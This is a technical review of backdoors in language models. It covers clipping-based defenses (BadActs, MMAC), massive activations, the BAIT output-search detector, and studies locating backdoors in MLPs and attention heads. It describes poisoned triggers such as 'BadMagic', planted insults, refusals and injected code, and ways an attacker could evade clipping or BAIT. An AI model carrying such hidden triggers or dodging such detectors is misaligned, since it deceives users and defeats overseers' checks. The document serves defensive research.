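A model's largest activation values depend more on its family than on its size or age. They rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, while in Gemma they rose steeply from the second generation to the third. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of their weights, the largest values were 14 to 23 times lower than in ordinary models of similar size. That comparison covers only two pairs of models, which may also have been trained differently.

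A defender can easily miss these values when measuring activations on a clean set. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, measured about −300 at the first token of Llama 3.1 8B. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found nothing above 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, although Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000 in the same tests. They recorded hidden states only at the positions of words, and Llama models normally start a text with a special marker, so the first token is not a word. A defender who collected statistics this way would get ranges that look reasonable, but applying those ranges to the marker would cut off the massive activations.

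### Ways to avoid cutting them off

Keeping separate statistics for the first token is easy because the defender knows where that token is. Periods and line breaks are harder because their positions change from text to text. Suppose the first period falls on the twelfth token in 5% of the clean texts and produces a large value there. A range computed for the twelfth position would mix these texts with the other 95%, and its upper limit would be only about 70% of the needed value. The defender would have to keep statistics for the token's role, such as the first period in the text, and check which tokens have such a role in each model.

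The defender could also exempt the affected dimensions from clipping. There are only a few of them, and a public copy of the base model may be enough to find them. Chen, Tian and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training to follow instructions, and found that the high values in the middle layers hardly changed. But an attacker who controls the training could teach the model to carry the trigger's signal in an exempt dimension, such as 1415, where it wouldn't be clipped.

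Fixing the massive activations at their clean averages and clipping everything else as usual would be safer, because an attacker cannot send a signal through activations that are fixed. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B still work normally when the massive activations are fixed this way. They tested this in only one layer, and nobody has combined it with a backdoor defense.

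One could also clip activations inside the MLP, before its output enters the hidden state. In Llama and Qwen models, the MLP multiplies two intermediate vectors element by element, and a final weight matrix, the down-projection, converts the product into the MLP's output. Raman and colleagues set the massive activations to zero just before or just after this matrix and measured perplexity on WikiText.

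| Model | Original | Zeroed before the down-projection | Zeroed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.57 | 6.24 | 1,138,151 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.94 | 7.15 | 21,601 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.36 | 4.37 | 1,309,212 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.52 | 6.64 | 71,836 |
| GPT-2 | 14.80 | 14.83 | 14.91 |

Zeroing before the matrix was nearly harmless in most of these models, though it raised the smallest Llama's perplexity on a second text collection, C4, from 10.79 to 14.77. Zeroing after the matrix broke every model except GPT-2. Replacing the values there with a mean did just as much damage, which seems to contradict the earlier result of Sun, Chen and colleagues. However, they averaged the same activation over many texts, whereas Raman and colleagues averaged over all the numbers in the tensor, which gives a value near zero.

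The gap between the last two columns is still puzzling. Raman and colleagues report that zeroing before the matrix also removes the massive activations from the hidden states, so the damage should be similar. The gap may be because the earlier edit leaves smaller values behind. An activation of 90 would not count as massive, but it could still dominate the first token's hidden state after RMSNorm and keep the attention sink working.

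An and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the inputs to the down-projection contain extreme values only in a few early and late layers. This may be the more useful fact for a defender, who could compute ordinary ranges for these inputs in the middle layers and clip them without encountering massive activations. However, a trigger's effect may not pass through these inputs, since attention layers can carry it from token to token without using the MLP.

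### Models trained without massive activations

Developers can also train models without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value not tied to any token. The head could then put its spare attention on that key, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance.

Kaul and colleagues changed the attention formula so that the weights may add up to less than 1:

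exp(x_i) / (1 + Σ exp(x_j))

Letting attention heads ignore every token removed the attention sink, but large activations remained. Kaul and colleagues traced them to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately and so favors particular dimensions. They therefore rotated the gradients into a different coordinate system before applying Adam's rule. With both changes, the share of attention on the first token fell from 65% to 3.3%. The kurtosis of the hidden states, a measure of how extreme the largest values are, fell from 1,657 to 3.1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so the three-sigma rule would suit such a model far better than a standard one.

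Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested similar changes in larger models, with 7 billion parameters. Adding another RMSNorm at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.8. A variant that normalized only the inputs to the attention scores cut the largest activation to 92. The models still had attention sinks, so a model can have sinks without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the same outcome for V-scale, a change that weakens the training signal along one path through the attention layers.

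These findings don't help someone who has already downloaded a finished model, except as a reason to choose a model family with smaller activations. They do show that massive activations are a by-product of common design choices. If developers widely adopt the changes that reduce them, the obstacle to clipping could shrink or disappear.

### Tests on models that write text

Apparently no one has published a test of BadActs on an autoregressive model. The closest experiment is in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026), which is about how attention works, not backdoors. In each of three models, Li took the three dimensions with the largest activations and fixed them at either zero or their median for that layer, between all layers and at every token. The table shows the effect on cross-entropy loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and on the share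 of attention that went to the first token.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention on first token before | Attention on first token after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.8 | 8.3 | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| Pythia-410m | 3.4 | 9.2 | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 67.5% | 4.9% |

Fixing three random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. Guessing evenly among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens would give a loss of 11.8, so the edited Llama did worse than random guessing. Its attention sink collapsed, and the weight on all other tokens rose from 32.5% to 95.1%. GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks but still broke down, so in those models the dimensions must matter for some other reason as well.

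Li's GPT-2 result differs from that of Raman and colleagues, who could safely zero the model's massive activations. They probably used a larger version of GPT-2, since one of the dimensions they list does not exist in the smaller versions. They also changed only individual values, whereas Li overwrote whole dimensions at every token. Li's edit is much harsher than clipping to a range, and Li tested it on only eight short texts. The experiment shows that a few dimensions can be indispensable, but not how clipping to a well-chosen range would affect the model.

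Engineers use activation ranges to protect models from hardware faults. A faulty chip can turn a small number into a huge one in the middle of a computation. The standard remedy is to record each layer's minimum and maximum on normal inputs and correct any value outside that range, according to slides for a conference talk by Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025). Their method, *FT2*, protects selected layers in seven generative models. It reduced the rate of silent errors in the output by an average of 92.92%, with an overhead of 3.42%.

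This is the best evidence that a model can still produce fluent text with range limits, but such ranges may be too wide to stop a backdoor. A single range for a whole layer has to include the massive activations, so in the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B, the upper limit would be above 2,557 for every dimension. That limit would catch a fault that produces a value of a million but miss a trigger that raises a few hundred activations from 0.2 to 5.

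Limiting activations along a single direction has also worked in chat models. *The Assistant Axis* sets a minimum for the hidden state's component along the assistant direction v, equal to the 25th percentile of that component over a large set of sample responses. The edit was applied to every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced harmful answers to prompts that told the model to play a harmful character by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The edit changes only the component along v, which may explain why it does so little damage to the model's abilities, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't know which direction to use.

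*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies caps and floors of this kind in one layer, and only to the tokens the model generates while reasoning. An edit like this never changes the massive activations at the first token of a conversation, because that token is part of the prompt.

A limit that works on one clean dataset may not suit other inputs. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds for the assistant direction computed from English text do not transfer to other languages. In a language whose normal hidden states lie below the English floor, the edit would change responses that need no correction. BadActs would have the same problem with thousands of ranges per layer, and a chatbot receives much more varied text than a film-review classifier.

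## What changes when the attacker's goal is not a single label?

A classifier picks from a short list of labels, so a defense can examine every output an attacker might want. A language model can write far too many replies to check one by one, and many of them mean the same thing. A defender can still clip activations while keeping clean replies stable, but has no direct way to check whether the model favors one output unusually strongly. But if the planted reply is nearly the same every time, the defender can often find it by searching for the reply itself.

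### Where classifier defenses use the list of labels

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut. Turning images of every other class into one chosen class normally takes large changes, but in a backdoored network a change the size of the trigger is enough. Their method takes each label y in turn as the possible target and looks for a small patch that sends clean images there. With Δ for the patch's colors and m for a mask that sets how much of each pixel the patch replaces, the altered image is

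x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search minimizes

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the classifier f assigns the altered images to y. The second keeps the patch small, because |m| is the sum of the values in the mask. After searching for every label, the method flags any label whose patch is unusually small compared with the others. It flagged all six backdoored networks in the main tests and none of their clean counterparts. On a network that recognizes 1,283 faces, each search took 14.6 seconds and the full set took 5.2 hours. Stopping unpromising searches early cut the total to 1.3 hours.

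Other defenses use the list of labels in less obvious ways. MMAC, the image defense that chooses activation caps by limiting margins, has to find the largest margin of every class. Its extension MMDF rules out the class that the original network chose and takes the best remaining one, which makes sense only if the other classes are real alternatives. BadActs, the text defense, tightens its clipping ranges while keeping the classifier's label scores on clean text close to their original values.

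### One target label, or only a finite list?

Neural Cleanse can handle more than one target label, but only if most labels are unaffected, because it looks for outliers. Suppose an attacker trains a ten-class network so that the trigger sends each class to the next one. The trigger then moves only one of the nine other classes into each label, so no label stands out. The margin-based detector MM-BD and methods that begin by guessing the attacker's target class have a similar weakness.

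MMAC treats every class as a possible target, so it needs only a finite list of classes. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on CIFAR-10 against two other kinds of attack, training five networks for each combination of trigger and attack. The table compares the average attack success rates (ASR), in percent, with those from the main tests.

| Trigger and defense | All classes sent to one | One class sent to one other | Each class sent to the next |
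|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet patch, MMAC | 2.21 | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| Blend, MMAC | 4.00 | 16.42 | 6.71 |
| Chessboard, MMAC | 26.19 | 57.96 | 2.42 |
| BadNet patch, MMDF | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Blend, MMDF | 1.24 | 9.22 | 2.51 |
| Chessboard, MMDF | 0.45 | 4.56 | 9.95 |

Having ten targets instead of one did little harm, and MMAC did much better against the chessboard. A trigger that affects only one class was harder to defend against. It has to outweigh only that class's features, so it may need less extra activation. The chessboard results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39.91 points around the average of 57.96%.

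MMAC, MMDF and BadActs therefore do not require the attack to have a single target label, but they do require a fixed set of outputs with a score for each. A model that writes text has no such set for whole replies.

### A backdoor as a shift in the distribution over replies

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, compare the two settings formally. Let I(x, k) be the input x with the trigger k inserted. In a classifier, the attacker wants one label b for every input:

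Pr[f(I(x, k)) = b] ≈ 1

In a generative model, the attacker wants the whole distribution over replies y to match a malicious one:

p_θ(y | I(x, k)) ≈ p_adv(y | x)

The right-hand side of the second line still depends on x. For example, a backdoored chatbot may use different insults for someone who asks about exercise and someone who asks about cloud computing, so there may be no single output that all triggered prompts share.

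Measuring the attack's success also requires judgment, because someone has to decide which replies count as malicious. Li and Kim define an evaluation function E(y, x, k) that is 1 if the reply shows the planted behavior and 0 otherwise. The same prompt can produce a malicious reply on one run and a normal one on the next, so the attack success rate (ASR) is the average of E over sampled replies as well as over prompts and triggers.

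The definition of a successful attack can change the measured success rate considerably. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor that made a model praise a candidate named Michael in ten different wordings. It counted a reply as a success only if it contained both the name and a compliment, and the success rate was 54%. In more than 80% of the failures examined, the reply had the compliment but not the name. Accepting any compliment would have raised the rate to around 90%.

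The number of possible outputs also rules out checking them one at a time. CIFAR-10 has ten classes. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible 20-token replies is

32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰

Nearly all possible replies are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Even a complete list would need to be sorted by meaning, because replies such as "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I'm unable to help" are the same answer in different words. Class labels such as "truck" and "deer" don't need this sorting because each is already a different answer.

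The defender can work around this by listing the suspected outputs. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) assumes a small set of clean prompts for each response the attacker might have chosen. This restores a finite list, but the defense covers only the responses the defender thought of.

### The standard triggers and behaviors

Much of the research on generative models uses the same few attacks from the BackdoorLLM benchmark, which combine a small set of triggers with a small set of behaviors. Li and Kim describe five trigger schemes and report how well each worked before any defense. The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, in percent.

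| Attack | Trigger | ASR, sentiment steering | ASR, targeted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" at a random position | 59.30 | 98.94 |
| VPI (virtual prompt injection) | "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | 13.68 | 73.99 |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start | 4.30 | 63.31 |
| MTBA (multi-trigger) | One of these three phrases, chosen at random | 3.52 | 95.83 |
| CTBA (composite trigger) | All three phrases at different positions | 60.00 | 77.98 |

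All five attacks use fixed strings as triggers. The Sleeper attack is named after research on sleeper agents, but its trigger here is a set phrase at the start of the instruction. A filter could look for that phrase, and the model doesn't have to infer the year from anything else.

Two of the sentiment attacks barely worked even without a defense. Cutting the Sleeper attack's ASR from 4.30% to zero is therefore a small improvement, and averaging that zero with the other four results makes the defense look better than it is. Two attacks were also weak on the larger LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, with ASRs of 3.05% for Sleeper and 6.50% for MTBA.

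In sentiment steering, the trigger makes the model hostile, with typical replies such as "You are stupid!" In targeted refusal, the model declines a harmless request, such as summarizing an essay. In code injection, the model writes the requested program but adds a malicious line. The benchmark uses a harmless stand-in that prints "pwned". Li and Kim tested code injection with the "BadMagic" trigger on two CodeLLaMA models, and the attack worked 67.36% of the time on one and 76.34% on the other.

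These behaviors resemble a single label to different degrees. A useful test is how much of the reply someone could predict from the attacker's goal alone:

1. Targeted refusal comes closest. The whole reply is one of a few stock sentences, whatever the prompt, and every reply either refuses or doesn't.
2. Code injection is in the middle. The added line is fixed, but the rest of the program depends on the request, and so does the place where the line appears.
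3. Sentiment steering is the furthest away in principle, because a hostile or favorable tone can run through any reply on any subject. The benchmark's version is easier than that, since many of its replies are short insults that vary little.

The table partly fits this order. Refusal had a higher ASR than sentiment steering with all five triggers on the smaller model and with four of the five on the larger one. Refusal may be easier to learn because the reply is nearly fixed. However, the two behaviors need different judges, so their rates are not strictly comparable.

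### What carries over from the clipping objective

MMAC and BadActs both choose their clipping limits by balancing two terms. One keeps the model's clean behavior stable, and it has a natural counterpart in generation. At each step, an autoregressive model is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. Let p be the original model's probabilities for the next token and p̄ those of the clipped model. For a clean prompt x and a reply y written by the original model, the defender can minimize

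mean over x, y and t of KL( p(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p̄(· | x, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the reply up to token t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ p̄) = Σ over tokens v of p(v) · log( p(v) / p̄(v) )

The divergence is zero when the original and clipped models give exactly the same probabilities. If the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and clipping changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.027.

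The divergence works better than the squared difference between scores that MMAC uses, because it weights each token by its probability. A squared difference would give every token's score equal weight, even though most of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary have almost no chance of coming next.

If the original model writes the replies, the expected divergences at successive tokens also sum to the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete replies. At 0.027 per token, a 200-token reply has a total divergence of about 5.4, so the clipped model is typically about 200 times less likely than the original to write exactly the same text. The new text may be just as good, so low divergence is a stricter requirement than good quality.

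However, the term evaluates the clipped model only on text that the original model wrote. In use, the clipped model continues its own text, so an odd early word may put it in a situation that the defender never measured.

The other term in MMAC, the limit on every class's margin, has no such counterpart. Applying it to the next token would penalize normal writing, because a good model should give "America" a probability close to 1 after "the United States of". Shen and colleagues measured how much probability backdoored models gave to each correct token of their training replies. Converted to a per-token average, it was between 0.79 and 0.91 on clean examples and between 0.97 and 1.00 on poisoned ones, depending on the model. Those ranges are close together, and individual tokens in ordinary text can easily have probabilities as high as those of the planted ones.

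Defining the margin over complete replies creates a different problem. If a trigger makes a model certain to refuse but the model divides its probability equally among ten phrasings, no phrasing leads the others, so the margin is zero even though the backdoor works every time. MMDF's correction fails for the same reason. If the defender rules out the reply the model chose, the best remaining reply is likely to be another refusal.

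The defender would need a margin between behaviors, such as the total probability of refusing compared with that of answering. This is possible for refusal, where there are only two outcomes, but the defender would already have to suspect that the attacker's goal is refusal. The search for large margins would also have to work on words instead of pixels.

BadActs keeps more of its objective when applied to generative models, because its second term narrows the clipping ranges without using the model's outputs. A defender could combine that term with the divergence to get a complete objective for a generative model. But without a margin term, the defense would probably miss triggers that act like the chessboard.

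The model's confidence over a run of tokens may be a partial substitute. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model writes the attacker's sequence with abnormally high and steady confidence. A model without a backdoor may do something similar when it reproduces a famous speech or a software license, so a cap on confidence would need exceptions for text that models have legitimately memorized.

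### Searching for a nearly fixed reply

A defender may not need to list every possible reply if the attacker wants only one. Many planted behaviors have a nearly fixed output, and BAIT searches for that output directly.

Searching for the trigger and the reply together, as a direct extension of Neural Cleanse would, works badly. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B and tried four existing search methods on it. The loss fluctuated and ended around 4.5 for all four, while the true trigger and reply would have given 0.1.

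BAIT works without the trigger by relying on a side effect of training a model to predict one token at a time. The model learns to produce the planted reply after the trigger, but it also learns to follow each word of that reply with the next. Given the first word, it tends to complete the reply even when the prompt has no trigger.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of when this should work. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned. Among all training replies that begin with the planted reply's opening, the poisoned share is

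ε · P(opening | trigger) / [ ε · P(opening | trigger) + (1 − ε) · P(opening | no trigger) ]

Suppose 1% of the examples are poisoned and all of their replies begin with "Click". If one in 10,000 clean replies also begins with "Click", about 99% of the replies that start this way are poisoned, and the model has learned to continue with the attacker's text. If the poisoned replies instead begin with "I", as do 5% of clean replies, about 17% of the replies that start with "I" are poisoned, and the first few steps will be much less certain.

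This reasoning treats the trigger's presence as unknown, although the prompt is part of the model's input. It still works, probably because the training data never contain the planted opening without the trigger, so no examples train the model to stop.

The search needs about 20 clean prompts and proceeds as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and add it to every prompt as the first word of the reply.
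2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
3. Measure how uncertain this average is by its entropy, −Σ p log p. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most likely token. If it is 1 or more, give up on this starting token. In between, try the five most likely tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident next step.
4. Repeat for up to 20 tokens, and compute the average probability of the chosen tokens. This is the Q-score.
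5. Do the same for every starting token, and report a backdoor if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Step 3 matters when the reply starts with common words. One planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always choosing the most likely token would have missed the backdoor. BAIT looked one token further and found that "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17.

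With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and replies of up to 20 tokens, the search makes at most about 640,000 token choices instead of considering about 10⁹⁰ possible replies. It took roughly five minutes on a LLaMA2-7B model and 40 minutes on Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary eight times as large.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and the reply together. It also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a set of 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. BAIT worked through OpenAI's API too, without access to weights or activations, and recovered word for word a command to delete a database that had been planted in a version of GPT-3.5.

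These results show that a large output space doesn't always protect the attacker, but the tests mostly used the easiest kind of target. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which gives a later account of the BAIT experiments, describes planted replies of 5 to 20 words. Shen and colleagues concentrate on attacks that give the same reply to every triggered prompt.

They also tried to defeat their own method, in one case by scattering words from the planted reply through clean training examples so that the model would learn not to complete the sentence without the trigger. When the attacker altered 40% of the training data in this way, half with the trigger and half without, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold. But the model's score on clean prompts fell by a third, and it gave the planted reply to about 9% of prompts without a trigger, so users might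 well notice. A lower threshold would also detect this model, since the corresponding clean model had a Q-score of 0.35.

Paraphrased targets were harder to detect. With 20 wordings of the praise for Michael and 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-score was only 0.53. A clean model in another test scored 0.57, so any threshold low enough to flag the backdoored model would also flag the clean one. The backdoor worked only 49% of the time under the strict judge. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the data, it worked 91% of the time, but the Q-score rose to 0.94 and BAIT detected it. However, an attacker who wanted a general slant could vary the wording much more than a short compliment about one person allows.

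Code may also be harder for BAIT. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will consistently write the rest of the planted reply when given a clean prompt and the reply's first token. A malicious line in a program depends more on its surroundings than a stock refusal does, so this assumption may hold less often for code.

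Another way to find the output is to make the model repeat its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that backdoored models can often be made to output complete poisoned examples, including the trigger, the prompt and the planted reply. This method can work even if the planted reply varies, but the model must have memorized some of the poisoned examples.

BAIT detects a backdoor without removing it, but the planted reply it recovers could help a defender do so. The defender could choose clipping limits that lower that reply's probability after every clean prompt that already includes the reply's first word, while the divergence term protects the model's other replies. This would replace MMAC's margin over all classes with a penalty on one suspected output. It could work for a stock refusal, but if the attacker wants the model to favor one company in whatever words fit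 the question, there is no single reply to penalize.

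## At which token and layer should an edit act in a model that writes text?

An edit usually works best on the hidden state, in the early or middle layers, at every token that can pass on the trigger's influence. Editing only at the last token of the prompt can work when the first word of the reply determines the outcome, as in a stock refusal. This is riskier for behavior that can start later in the reply, because the model can still attend to the trigger in the prompt as it generates text. Researchers disagree about which parts of a model hold a backdoor, but much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

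A text classifier computes its label from a single vector, so the defender has little to decide about where to edit. In an autoregressive model, the trigger can appear anywhere in the prompt, and each token of the reply depends on a new hidden state that the defender's edit may not have changed.

### How later tokens read the trigger

Tokens exchange information only in the attention layers. For each token s, an attention head turns the hidden state h_s into a key k_s = W_k h_s and a value v_s = W_v h_s. A later token t forms a query q_t = W_q h_t and compares it with the keys to decide how much to read from each token:

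a_ts = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ over r ≤ t of exp(q_t · k_r / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. The head's output at token t is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight a_ts. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model computes them once, stores them for every layer, and reuses them for each new token.

Suppose that in the prompt "Name three BadMagic movie stars", the hidden state of "BadMagic" carries a trigger signal of strength 5. At every later token, one head in layer 10 and another in layer 20 each give "BadMagic" 30% of their attention, so each adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to the signal at that token. The model writes an insult if the signal at the latest token exceeds 2.

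The model predicts the first word of the reply from the last prompt token, "stars", and the second word from the first word. The table shows how much signal reaches each prediction if nothing else creates or removes it.

| Where the defender removes the signal | Signal for first word | Signal for second word |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Last prompt token, after layer 12 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
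| Last prompt token, after every layer | 0 | 3.0 |
| Last prompt token and each generated token, after layer 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All prompt tokens, after layer 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the edit lets the model begin with a normal word, such as "Tom". But "Tom" then passes through all the layers as a new token, attends to the stored keys and values of "BadMagic", and receives the full signal again. In the last row, the defender cleans the hidden state of "BadMagic" before layer 10 computes its key and value from it, so all later tokens attend to the cleaned version. This requires only one pass over the prompt.

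A real backdoor might not resume after a normal first word. If the planted reply always started right after the prompt in training, the model never saw a normal opening turn into an insult. But an attacker could train the model to switch partway through a reply, and code injection often requires this, since the malicious line can come well into a program.

Some backdoors have no trigger token to edit. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. A method that estimates each token's contribution to the output singled out the trigger word "cf" in an ordinary backdoored model. With the length trigger, the contributions were spread around and after the point where the text became long enough to activate the backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would therefore have to edit all prompt tokens.

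### Early layers, many layers or a few attention heads?

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on passages from books, 3% of which contained the trigger phrase "albert and james" followed later by a toxic sentence. To locate the backdoor, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR), which was 29% before any change, should fall if the backdoor depends on what that module computes from the trigger.

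| Layer | ASR with attention output averaged | ASR with MLP output averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 26% | 13% |
| 4 | 26% | 19% |
| 5 | 29% | 30% |
| 6 | 25% | 13% |
| 7 | 23% | 25% |
| 8 | 26% | 25% |

Averaging the modules of layer 1 made the text incoherent, so the zero for that layer means little. In the other layers, the early MLPs mattered most, and modules above layer 8 had no significant effect. In a three-layer toy model, averaging any MLP removed the backdoor completely.

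To check the location, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with a much simpler operation,

f(h) = Σ σ_i (a_i · h) a_i

where the a_i are the two main directions in which the MLP's outputs vary and the σ_i are adjustable strengths. Averaging both MLPs had cut the ASR to 12%. With the simple replacements, they could raise it back to 19% or lower it to 7% by changing only the strengths. The replacements therefore reproduced part of the backdoor, but not all of it.

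Li and Kim reached a different conclusion with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. They compared the weights before and after poisoning and reset selected changes to zero. Their method needs the original weights, so it is useful for studying backdoors but can't protect someone who has only the poisoned model.

| Changes reset to zero | Backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|
| All attention layers | Still works |
| All MLPs | Gone |
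| MLPs in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Still works |
| MLPs in 12 or more consecutive blocks | Gone |
| MLPs and attention in 4 to 6 consecutive blocks | Gone |

The backdoor also survived when Li and Kim moved the MLP changes to different layers of the 32-layer transformer. They conclude that many MLPs store copies of the link between trigger and behavior, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal.

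Their further claim that any single changed block can activate the backdoor is harder to accept, because resetting 12 blocks removes the backdoor even though 20 changed blocks remain. The results fit better with many small contributions that have to add up to a certain strength. That would also explain why fewer MLPs need resetting when the attention changes are also reset.

Attention heads looked much more important to Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*. They planted three backdoors each in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recorded every head's output at the last token of triggered prompts, and averaged it over the prompts. They then inserted one head's average into a clean prompt x and measured how much more likely the planted reply y′ became:

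P(y′ | x, with the head's average inserted)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

The exponent 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in y′, converts the probability of the whole reply into an average per token. Most heads had almost no effect, but one in layer 30 of Llama raised the probability by about 20%. When Yu and colleagues silenced the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, the attack success rate of a backdoor that made Llama comply with harmful requests fell from 75.78% to 3.52%.

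### Why the findings differ

Li and Kim undid the changes that poisoning had made to the weights, whereas Yu and colleagues removed the heads' output while the model ran. A head may have learned to copy unusual words before the poisoning. Restoring its earlier weights would then do nothing, but removing its output would stop it from carrying the trigger's signal to the reply. Some heads must carry that signal in any case, because an MLP processes each token separately and cannot move information between them.

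Yu and colleagues also chose their heads by inserting activity into clean prompts, which tests whether a head can help start the backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel instead removed activity, testing whether the backdoor needs a module. If a model has several copies of a mechanism, each may be able to start the behavior even though none is necessary. The head experiments give some evidence of this, since silencing the top eight heads left the ASR of Llama's stock-refusal backdoor at 99.22%, and silencing 32 left it at 69.53%.

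The models and backdoors also differed. A backdoor that works 29% of the time in a small model may have fewer copies than a strong one in a model twenty times as large. Training can also change a backdoor's location. When Lamparth and Reuel froze a single MLP during poisoning, the ASR reached only 12% to 14%, whether the MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. Yet averaging a late MLP after normal poisoning had little effect, so an edit can't necessarily remove a backdoor at a layer where freezing the MLP during training would have hindered it.

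A more useful comparison for editing activations is between the output of a single module and the hidden state, which is the sum of all module outputs so far. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLM Forensics* using Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers deliberately gave it harmless backdoors. One Latin phrase makes it continue English text in French, and another makes it switch to German. The team trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They then removed features that responded to the trigger as the model generated text.

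At layer 15, features from the attention output, the MLP output and the hidden state could all identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but only removing the hidden-state features did much to weaken the backdoor. In the strongest French example, the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French fell from 82% to 3%. In a German example, the share fell from 92% to zero. One attention feature recognized the French trigger without error, yet removing the attention features selected in that run had no effect. The trigger's signal was probably already in the hidden state by layer 15, so changing what one more module added could not remove it.

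The layer mattered too. Removing the selected features at the last layer slightly raised the rate of French continuations, from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues suggest that by that point the hidden state mostly reflects the choice of French rather than a separate trigger signal that an edit could remove.

At layer 15, replacing the hidden state with reconstructions from two of the autoencoders trained without the trigger cut switching to French to 16% and switching to German to zero, before the team removed any features. This resembles a purification method, since an autoencoder trained only on clean text may have no feature for the trigger and so fail to reproduce it. The team excluded these cases because it wanted to measure the effect of removing features. Using this as a defense would require checking that the reconstructed states still support normal writing, including ordinary French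 and German.

### Editing the last prompt token

The last prompt token is an attractive target because it is the only one that can attend to the whole prompt. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the French trigger's effect in Gaperon-8B passes through that token. The nine-token trigger came at the end of the prompt. The team ran the model with the trigger intact and with its tokens disrupted, then swapped individual hidden states between the two runs.

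Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the signal into the last of the nine trigger tokens. About ten heads together accounted for 20% to 25% of the effect, and no single head accounted for more than about 3%. Once the signal had been gathered, replacing the last token's hidden state in any one layer removed nearly all of the preference for French. From layer 28 onward, disrupting the other eight trigger tokens had little effect.

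This seems to contradict the earlier example, in which the trigger remained readable after an edit to the last token. But Kulumba and colleagues measured only the scores for the next token, so they did not test whether the signal could reappear at later words. Their prompts also ended with part of the trigger, whereas a chat prompt normally has other words or formatting markers after the trigger, and these can carry the signal too.

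Replacing the whole hidden state is also too destructive for a practical defense, and it sometimes produced nonsense. A narrower edit is hard to choose because the triggered hidden states did not look like French through much of the middle and later layers. A classifier that recognized ordinary French text at every layer labeled them as English there, so a defender who searched those layers for signs of the planted behavior would have missed them.

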